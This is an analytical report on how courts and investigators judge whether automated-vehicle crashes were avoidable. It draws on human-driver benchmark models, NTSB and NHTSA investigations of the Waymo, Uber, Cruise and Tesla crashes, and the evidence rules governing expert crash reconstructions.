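2. It predicts many possible paths for that vehicle, and favours lawful ones unless the vehicle has already started to break the rules.
3. It scores its own current plan on avoiding a collision, keeping up its speed, staying in lane and not braking or steering harshly. Bad scores add up as surprise.
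4. Once the surprise passes a threshold, it looks for a better plan among a limited number of candidates. Until then it carries on.

The model can therefore brake, then swerve if it detects that braking isn't enough. It also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving the foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly and an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a vehicle turns right at a junction without giving way. In this third situation, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. When the oncoming vehicle headed straight for the driver, with no clear way to avoid it, most people in the simulator hit it, and so did the model in 82% of runs. When the researchers had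 the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%.

This is a good result for psychology but a problem for using the model as a standard, because the people in the experiments it was fitted to may not have been careful or competent drivers. Using a version that hits the oncoming vehicle 82% of the time as the standard would excuse most such crashes, and using one that hits it 52% of the time would excuse about half. The data can show which version drives more like people do, but someone still has to decide how good a driver the law should expect.

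The published model would also need more work before an expert could use it on the invented crash. Schumann and colleagues tested it only in encounters with other vehicles. They say it needs further measures of what drivers can perceive before it can deal with a pedestrian moving into the street, and that it doesn't account for darkness or glare. It also needs a fuller way of reasoning about people hidden behind obstacles. Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether, but all three tests in the paper concern the response to an emergency.

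An opposing expert would point out Waymo's ties to the model. The preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that Waymo employed four of the researchers and funded part of the work at Delft. Waymo has released the research code, so outsiders can check it, but the licence covers only non-commercial purposes such as research and teaching. A claimant's paid expert might therefore need Waymo's permission to use the code.

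### Careful and competent drivers in UN rules

UN Regulation 157, on motorway lane-keeping, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. They help authorities decide which collisions an automated system should have prevented. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model responds when another car cuts in.

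The first model's response begins when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Risk perception takes 0.4 seconds. Braking starts 0.75 seconds after that, provided a collision is less than two seconds away, and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 metres per second squared. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes gently at a slight risk and harder as the danger grows, up to 6 metres per second squared.

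The first model is meant for motorway traffic, but its timings illustrate how such a standard would apply to the invented crash. A driver with those timings would start braking 1.15 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out and stop about 2 metres short of her, so by that standard the controller braked too late.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each model take over. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the drivers, and the researchers considered it overly careful. Using only near-crashes favours the human drivers, since all of them had avoided a crash. This bias is probably small, because only three of the 685 events in the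 original pool were crashes.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use such models to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Their program, CARS, steers one simulated vehicle into conflict with an automated car. If the two collide, the program repeats the other vehicle's movements exactly but lets a reference driver control the automated car's speed. Write C = 1 for a collision and C = 0 for none. CARS attributes the collision to the automated system if

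C(automated system) = 1 and C(reference driver) = 0.

This rule tests two of the four findings at once. The reference driver sets the standard, and the rerun shows whether meeting that standard would have prevented the collision. The rerun doesn't show whether a real car's failure came from its software or a faulty sensor.

Xiao and colleagues used three reference models to judge whether their collisions were avoidable. In city traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 88.7% of them, a Japanese careful-driver model avoided 79.7%, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules, avoided 97.1%. All three avoided 73.8% of the collisions and none avoided 2.2%, so for the remaining 24%, whether a collision was judged avoidable depended on the model chosen. An expert who reports only one model could be hiding such a disagreement.

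Xiao and colleagues designed CARS to produce avoidable collisions, so these percentages don't show how many real crashes are avoidable. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 7.3% of the collisions produced by STRIVE, an older and much less selective program, so simply counting STRIVE's collisions would give a very misleading picture of the system under test. All the road users in these tests were vehicles, and the reference models can brake but not steer. In roundabouts, where braking alone often isn't enough, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 57.5% of CARS's collisions.

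Some researchers use a purely physical test instead. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests how driving networks react to sudden hazards, counts a collision as unavoidable if the car couldn't have prevented it by braking at up to 8 metres per second squared from its measured speed. This avoids arguments about human reaction times, but it takes the car's speed at that moment as given, without considering whether the car should have been going slower. The same assumption caused most of the disagreement about a January 2026 collision in California.

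### The collision in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report dated 3 March, gives the fullest account. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica. With nobody on board, it turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing at the junction in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front, and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

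The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph on a dry road in clear weather. It braked, but hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy the human's car would have had. Waymo calls this a demonstration of its "material safety benefit". The Robot Report points out that outsiders can't easily check the human figure because Waymo hasn't released the video.

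Philip Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that comparison with a model like NIEON starts too late, because it covers only the reaction to a child who has already appeared and not whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand. He would compare the car with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks in view. He writes that a child emerging between vehicles is an ordinary event at school dropoff. He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human*, that older drivers have much better safety records than young drivers despite slower reflexes.

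NHTSA is asking much the same question as Koopman. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation on 28 January, asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency also plans to examine whether the car kept to posted speed limits and what it did after the impact. NHTSA says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. In either case, a driver could have seen the vehicles, and perhaps guessed that children might get out, before she appeared.

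The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give a probable cause. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, according to the report, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The car hit her at 17 mph, which was 8 mph below the limit there. The report doesn't give the car's speed inside the school zone, but a car can gain 2 mph in 40 feet with ordinary acceleration, so it may have kept to the 15 mph limit.

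### What changes if the clock starts earlier?

Waymo's post gives speeds but no distances or response times, so this arithmetic is only illustrative. Assume the car and the human both brake at a constant 8 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later than the car. Covering 2 metres at 17 mph takes about 0.26 seconds, so on these assumptions, Waymo's claim implies that its car responds that much sooner than the human.

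The result is sensitive to small changes in the model. A human who responded a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who responded a tenth of a second later would have hit her at about 16 mph. If the human in Waymo's model also brakes less hard than the car, the difference between their response times is smaller.

If the human needs one second to respond and the car needs about 0.74 seconds, the girl must have appeared about 8.8 metres ahead of the car. In the table, that distance stays fixed and only the approach speed changes.

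| Approach speed | With the car's response time | With the human's response time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, the limit at the crash site | Hits her at 24 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph, the actual speed | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph, the limit in the adjacent zone | Stops about 1 m short | Hits her at 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops about 3 m short | Stops about 1.6 m short |

Which driver does better depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts when the girl appears, both drivers are going 17 mph and the car does better. If it starts when the car turns into the street, a careful human might slow to 12 mph and avoid hitting her despite reacting more slowly than the car. The one-second response time is invented, but at 12 mph the human stops in time for any response time above 0.3 seconds.

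Keeping the distance fixed is a simplification, because a slower car would have been somewhere else when the girl ran out. She was crossing from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. A car that arrived slightly later might have missed her.

The top row of the table supports Waymo, since a human driving at the legal limit would have hit her at full speed. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones. That is a good reason to think the car did better than many drivers would have, but it is a weaker answer to Koopman, who is asking about careful drivers.

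The weakness of Koopman's standard is hindsight. Once a child has been hurt, it is easy to say that any careful driver would have slowed to 12 mph, and an expert who is free to choose that speed can determine the verdict. She could reduce that risk by measuring how fast drivers pass the same school at the same hour, but most of them may be driving too fast. She could also consider how much time the precaution would take. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about five and a half seconds longer, which is a small delay outside a school at drop-off time.

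The planned speed in the car's log could settle part of the dispute. The robotaxi had just pulled away from a stop sign, so it might have been holding 17 mph because it had detected children, or accelerating towards 25. If the planned speed was 17 mph or lower, Waymo could argue that its car was already driving cautiously. If it was 25, Koopman's objection would be much harder to answer, however quickly the car braked.

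## What have official crash investigations established?

The NTSB is investigating why the collision in Santa Monica happened, and NHTSA is investigating whether the cars have a defect that calls for a recall. Neither agency decides whether anyone owes the girl compensation. But federal investigators can get data that an injured person might spend years asking for, so their work on other crashes is a good guide to what such data can prove.

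### Probable cause and safety defect

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, determines their "probable cause" and recommends changes, but it can't order a recall. It often also names contributing factors, some of which, such as weak supervision by a state government, are unrelated to the product.

NHTSA regulates cars and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the agency can prove a defect from a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. NHTSA therefore tends to look for a pattern across many cars, while the NTSB usually starts from one crash. A NHTSA defect investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation. The agency must then carry out a more detailed engineering analysis before it can seek a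 recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

The NTSB can therefore name a distracted driver as the probable cause of a crash even when the software also had a serious design defect. Its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, nearly does this.

### Tempe: the software that kept starting again

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was crossing away from any crosswalk, under street lighting. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software was doing:

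| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Expected it to stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Expected it to stay still, then to drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected it to stay still, then to ride along the next lane |
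| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian with plenty of time for the car to respond. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

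Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, it was designed only to slow gradually, not to brake hard to make the impact less severe.

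The logged speeds suggest that the delay did not cause her death. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. Uber's limits allowed a deceleration of at most 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The rough calculations below assume that she stays in the car's path.

| Correction | Result |
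|---|---|
| Predict her path correctly 2.6 s before impact, and brake within Uber's limits | Stops about 8 m short |
| Remove the delay at 1.2 s, and brake within Uber's limits | Hits her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 |
| Remove the delay, and brake at 7 m/s² at once | Hits her at about 17 mph |
| Remove the delay, and brake at 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.5 m short |

The last row uses roughly the average deceleration that Tempe police calculated for that car on that road. The time real brakes take to build up pressure would probably use up the margin. Removing the delay alone would have done little, because the limit on how quickly braking could increase would have remained. A claimant would do better to focus on the discarded tracking history, since correcting that early enough would have prevented the collision without harder braking.

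The system reported no sensor failures, and investigators found no mechanical fault that could have affected the car, which is good evidence that the software was responsible for the missing brake command. But the operator had a separate duty to brake. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, while her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

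The dashcam video could easily mislead a jury about what the operator could have seen. The woman first appears in it about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing, with a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres). The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew where to look, so an ordinary driver might have needed to get closer. Even so, 194 metres is about five times the distance the car covered in its last two seconds, which was about 38 metres.

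The NTSB's report also bears on whether the design was acceptable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so the company had good reason to expect such a pedestrian. Uber could answer that the car was a prototype with a human supervisor, but the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's limitations.

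### What Volvo and Uber simulated afterwards

Both companies ran simulations for the investigation. Volvo tested the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The factory system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which slowed the car enough for her to get out of its way in 17 of the variations. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

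Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic at night. The impact speeds also look too low. Slowing from about 43 mph to less than 10 mph is a reduction of more than 33 mph, but according to the NTSB, the system could reduce speed by at most 28 mph before hitting a pedestrian. An opposing expert would want to examine Volvo's braking model.

Uber reran the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to prevent the collision. It kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it no longer delayed emergency braking.

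By then Uber had known about this crash for six months, so the result is weaker evidence of what the company could have built by March. But keeping a list of an object's past positions doesn't seem to require technology that was unavailable in March. A claimant could propose that change as a safer design and test it on its own.

### Cruise: two impacts and a drag

The most detailed investigation of a robotaxi crash was unofficial. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman, and then a Cruise robotaxi hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. It came to rest with a rear wheel on her leg, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). She survived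 with serious injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and did not register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb. The car tried to pull over for safety at 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath, instead of making an emergency stop where it was.

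There is strong evidence that the software caused the car to drag the woman. Exponent found no problem with the sensors, according to Fox Business. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her.

Fox Business also reports that Exponent found a human driver would have performed better. Showing this for the drag requires no simulation, because a careful driver who had just hit somebody would stop and look before moving the car. The drag would not have happened if the software had kept the car where it was, but a court would still need medical evidence to separate the injuries caused by the drag from those caused by the two impacts.

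Whether a human could have avoided the robotaxi's first impact is harder to answer and, as in Santa Monica, depends on when the comparison begins. If it begins when the woman entered the robotaxi's lane, even an alert driver may have had too little time. But Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. A cautious driver with the same information might have slowed down as soon as the woman and the car seemed likely to collide. Rerunning the event with that earlier braking, at the recorded speeds and distances, would test whether it could have prevented the robotaxi's first impact.

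Cruise's role makes Exponent's report harder to use as evidence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, the department said, Cruise had failed to disclose the drag in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledges this in a statement. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators. A judge at the state's utilities regulator then ordered Cruise to file the law firm's report with a proposed settlement, and Cruise gave notice in its filing that it had released the report to the public. Exponent's findings are damaging to its own client, which is a reason to believe them, but the published version of its analysis is redacted, so an outside expert can't use it to rerun the crash.

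### Two Texas crashes and the question of who was driving

On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both people inside. Early reports claimed that nobody had been at the wheel.

The preliminary findings that NTSB (2021) published that May already made this unlikely. The owner's home security video showed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. The car travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. Tesla's Autopilot needs both adaptive cruise control and Autosteer, but when investigators tested an identical car at the site, only the cruise control would switch on.

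The car drove out of the camera's view, so the video alone couldn't rule out that the occupants later changed seats. The test drive showed what an identical model would do, but the test car's software or map might have differed from the crashed car's. The fire had destroyed the main data storage and damaged the module that controls the airbags and seat belts. The NTSB's laboratory repaired the module, and the recovered data, together with the test drive, disproved the claim that nobody was at the wheel.

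The other crash happened in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 drove straight across a junction where the road ended and traffic had to turn right. It hit a house and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver, Michael Butler, told police he had passed out while using Tesla's driver assistance. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" (FSD is Full Self-Driving). Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

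Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* reports his account. NTSB's later preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), dated 15 July, broadly agrees. It says that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

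Some of the coverage went further than the NTSB. The Next Web wrote that the finding cleared Tesla's software in this crash. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) ran under a headline saying that a human had been steering. In its account, the NTSB mentions the accelerator but not who or what was steering, and it says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation.

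The car's failure to turn right reveals little about the steering, because neither a human nor the software could have made the turn at 70 mph. At that speed, a turn with a radius of 10 metres requires a sideways acceleration of about ten times gravity, and ordinary tyres can produce roughly one times gravity.

The pedal data are good evidence that the software did not choose the speed. They don't show why the pedal was down, because a driver who collapsed with his foot on it could leave much the same record as one who pressed it on purpose. Video of the driver, if the car recorded any, might show which happened. The pedal sensor could also have been wrong, as some Toyota owners claimed about their cars. AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026) reports that federal regulators have rejected such complaints about 2.2 million Teslas and concluded that drivers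 had pressed the wrong pedal. That makes a false signal less likely here, although the finding concerns other crashes.

Avila's family could accept the pedal data and still argue that the design was defective. They might say that a car with cameras and a map should not allow full acceleration towards a house at more than twice the speed limit, especially if its driver is unresponsive. Tesla could reply that drivers must be able to override the software and sometimes need full power to escape danger. An expert would test the family's argument by rerunning the approach with a limit on acceleration, then checking how often that limit would interfere with legitimate driving. Rerunning the approach with the pedal released would instead test whether the software would have made the turn on its own.

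### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA is investigating whether crashes involving Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust share a defect. It opened the inquiry in October 2024, after Tesla had reported four such crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA suspects that this software fails to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found similar crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of these FSD lost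 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Because the alleged defect is in a driver-assistance system, NHTSA only has to prove that the car should detect when its cameras' view is obscured and hand over to the driver early enough, not that a camera should see through glare. An earlier warning might not have prevented every crash, though, because the same glare might have blinded a driver who was already watching the road.

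Tesla ran its own counterfactual test of an update to the detection software. It had begun developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even if it would have prevented all three, the other six would presumably still have happened, so a claimant in one of those six would need to propose a different design.

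Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD drives into low sun and either copes or warns the driver in time. NHTSA selected these crashes because visibility was poor, so the repeated failure to warn the driver is more informative than the poor visibility they share. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting.

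NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on the day it closed the first stage. It now estimates that the inquiry covers 3,203,754 cars, and is examining six more crashes. On 2 July it sent Tesla a 24-part request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). In one part, NHTSA demands an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to complete one of them. By early December the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the inquiry.

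That document's title doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded. If they found that radar prevented crashes of this kind, a claimant could cite that finding to argue that keeping the radar was a reasonable alternative design. Testing that argument by replay would be awkward because a car built without radar has no radar data, so an expert would have to simulate what radar would have detected.

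### Relying on the company to read its own data

The NTSB normally invites the companies involved to take part in its investigations because they understand their own systems. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the Tempe investigation, lists three people in the group that studied the software: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor recordings, which the investigators used to build their timeline. Tesla is also a party to the Katy investigation.

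This arrangement makes practical sense because only the company can readily interpret the log formats, and an agency decoding the logs alone would take far longer and might make mistakes. But the company may choose what to extract, or explain an ambiguous entry in its own favour.

Investigators can check some of the data against other records. In Tempe, the NTSB confirmed that Uber's data on the car's movements matched separate recordings from the Volvo's factory-fitted modules. But those modules could not show whether Uber's software had classified the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle, so the most important entries in the timeline depend on Uber's data. Those entries embarrassed the company, which makes it less likely that anyone had altered them. Data that clear a company deserve a closer check. In Katy, investigators could compare the recorded speed with security-camera footage, but the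 footage wouldn't show the pedal's position.

Some crash data reach investigators late or never. Senator Markey's office points out that if a crash destroys a Tesla's communication system, the company's automatic reporting receives nothing, so the worst crashes may be missing from its figures. In August 2025, NHTSA began auditing Tesla's crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that numerous reports described crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. An agency could easily miss a pattern when reports arrive that late.

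### Using the findings in a civil suit

Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), no part of an NTSB accident report may be admitted or used in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in it. The Board's investigations have no opposing parties and no formal issues, so nobody cross-examines witnesses as they would at a trial. The rule makes it easier for companies to cooperate with investigators.

The bar applies to both sides. In a lawsuit over the Tempe crash, it would have stopped a claimant from using the Board's criticism of Uber's risk assessment and Uber from telling the jury that the Board considered the operator's inattention the probable cause.

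The NTSB's regulations distinguish the Board's report from its investigators' factual reports, which the statute doesn't bar from evidence. The factual report on Uber's software contains much the same second-by-second timeline as the Board's report and describes the delay before braking, but it doesn't determine a probable cause. A claimant could offer it in evidence, subject to the usual rules, and have her own expert explain what it means. She generally couldn't ask the NTSB's investigators to explain it, because the regulations limit their testimony to facts they observed and bar opinions.

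Section 1154(b) does not cover NHTSA's documents. In federal court, findings from an official investigation can be admissible unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. But when NHTSA opens an investigation, it has only suspicions to report, and a judge may decide that a jury would give them too much weight. A claimant in one of the nine visibility crashes would benefit more from the data Tesla sends to the agency, if she can obtain them, than from the existence of the inquiry.

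## How do courts handle rival reconstructions?

A claimant who can't ask the NTSB's investigators for their opinions needs an expert of her own. The company will hire one too, and the two experts' reconstructions of the crash may contradict each other. In an American trial, the judge decides what each expert may tell the jury, and the jury decides whom to believe. For example, the judge in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, ruled on the experts' opinions one at a time.

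### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal court. The side that calls a qualified expert must show that four things are more likely than not true: her specialised knowledge will help the jury, she has enough facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she has applied them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assess the reliability of an expert's method by asking whether anyone has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether people in the field generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre, the Court held that judges must also assess the reliability of engineers' testimony and may adapt these questions to do so.

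For a crash replay, the hardest question is probably how often the method gives wrong answers. A judge could ask how closely the simulator reproduces real drives, how often identical runs end differently, and how many pedestrians the network misses in rendered images but detects in real ones. Evidence that many companies use the same simulator would not answer these questions.

A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 clarified that judges must be satisfied that an expert's testimony has a sufficient basis before admitting it. Many judges had left gaps in an expert's data or reasoning for the jury to weigh, which the drafting committee called an incorrect application of the rule.

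### Animations, simulations and re-enactments

California's Supreme Court distinguished animations from simulations in *People v. Duenas* (2012), a murder case in which prosecutors showed an animation of the shooting. An animation illustrates a conclusion that a witness reached by other means, so it has to be a fair picture of the testimony. A simulation has to come from a reliable method because it calculates what happened, which makes its output evidence in itself.

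Federal courts have had a separate rule for illustrative aids, Rule 107, since December 2024. A judge may allow one unless dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its usefulness. The jury normally can't take it into the deliberation room.

Suppose the expert in the invented crash works out from the log that the car braked two seconds late, then has an artist draw the scene for a video, which makes it an animation. If she instead runs a retrained network in a simulated street and the car stops in time, nobody knew that result before the run, so she has to defend the simulator under Rule 702. The two videos could look identical in court, but a lawyer can tell them apart by asking whether anything in the video came from the program alone. The distinction matters more as rendered streets become realistic enough for jurors to mistake them for recordings.

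Physical re-enactments have to pass a "substantial similarity" test. In *Benavides*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida quoted the standard that conditions must be "so nearly the same in substantial particulars as to afford a fair comparison". They need not be identical, and what counts as substantial depends on the question the re-enactment is meant to answer. The colour of a parked car may not matter in a re-enactment that tests brakes, but it could matter a great deal in one that tests cameras at night.

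A test that only demonstrates a general principle doesn't have to replicate the accident. In *Heath v. Suzuki* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit let jurors see tests that illustrated the physics of rollovers because nobody had offered them as a re-enactment. Each side therefore has a reason to call its own test a demonstration and the other side's a re-enactment.

### A proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

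Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers a program's output without an expert to explain it. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to fill that gap. Output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same evidence would have to meet them when presented by a witness. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

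Public comment on the proposal closed on 16 February 2026. It can't take effect before December 2027, even if it passes every remaining stage on the usual timetable. Some critics fear it would encourage parties to do without an expert, when judges could simply require one.

The rule would probably change little for a full crash replay, which already needs an expert to explain it. It could matter if a police officer typed a few measurements into a commercial program and brought the resulting reconstruction to court.

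The proposed rule's effect on a car's own log should depend on what the log is offered to prove. If a log labels a pedestrian as a bicycle, a claimant can use the entry to show what the software computed, even if the software was unreliable. She would have to show that the log is authentic, but not that the label is correct, since she is trying to prove that the software made an error. If a company offered the same entry to prove that there really was a bicycle, it would be relying on the network's accuracy, and the proposed rule might then apply.

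### Moore's five opinions

On 26 June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on five opinions from Alan Moore, the claimants' accident reconstruction engineer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's order admits three and excludes two:

| Moore's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive | Admitted | The car's logs showed repeated inattention |
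| Autopilot should not have worked on that road | Admitted | Tesla's own manual, the car's location data and rival systems with such limits |
| The car should have warned the driver or braked | Admitted | The logs and video showed that it detected obstacles and did neither |
| Tesla gave owners too little training | Excluded | Moore didn't say what training was missing or how it would have helped |
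| Releasing "beta" software created a significant risk | Excluded | Moore didn't explain what "beta" meant or why it was more dangerous |

Autopilot monitored a driver's attention by measuring the turning force of his hands on the wheel. After three warnings, it locked him out for the rest of the drive (a "strikeout" in the order). George McGee, the driver, had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again, which took him 2.5 minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Moore believed that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash.

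Tesla replied that week-long lockouts would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been locked out that day. Bloom found this argument persuasive, but she admitted the opinion because *Daubert* requires reliability, not certainty. Moore had good data for the inference, and Tesla's lawyers could point out its weakness on cross-examination.

Moore also argued that the threat of a week without Autopilot would have made McGee more careful, since he used it for 84% to 91% of his driving time. Moore cited undocumented conversations with Tesla owners who had faced a similar lockout, which he called an empirical study. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study, but let him rely on the conversations as professional experience. She also noted that Tesla had later adopted a seven-day suspension.

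She saw no contradiction between Moore's two arguments. Either the threat of a lockout would have improved McGee's driving, or he would have kept collecting strikeouts and probably been locked out that day. But a driver could also pay enough attention to avoid lockouts and still reach for a dropped phone once. Moore conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot. Moore's opinion was reasonable, but it was a prediction about how a person would behave, which no replay of the software could have tested.

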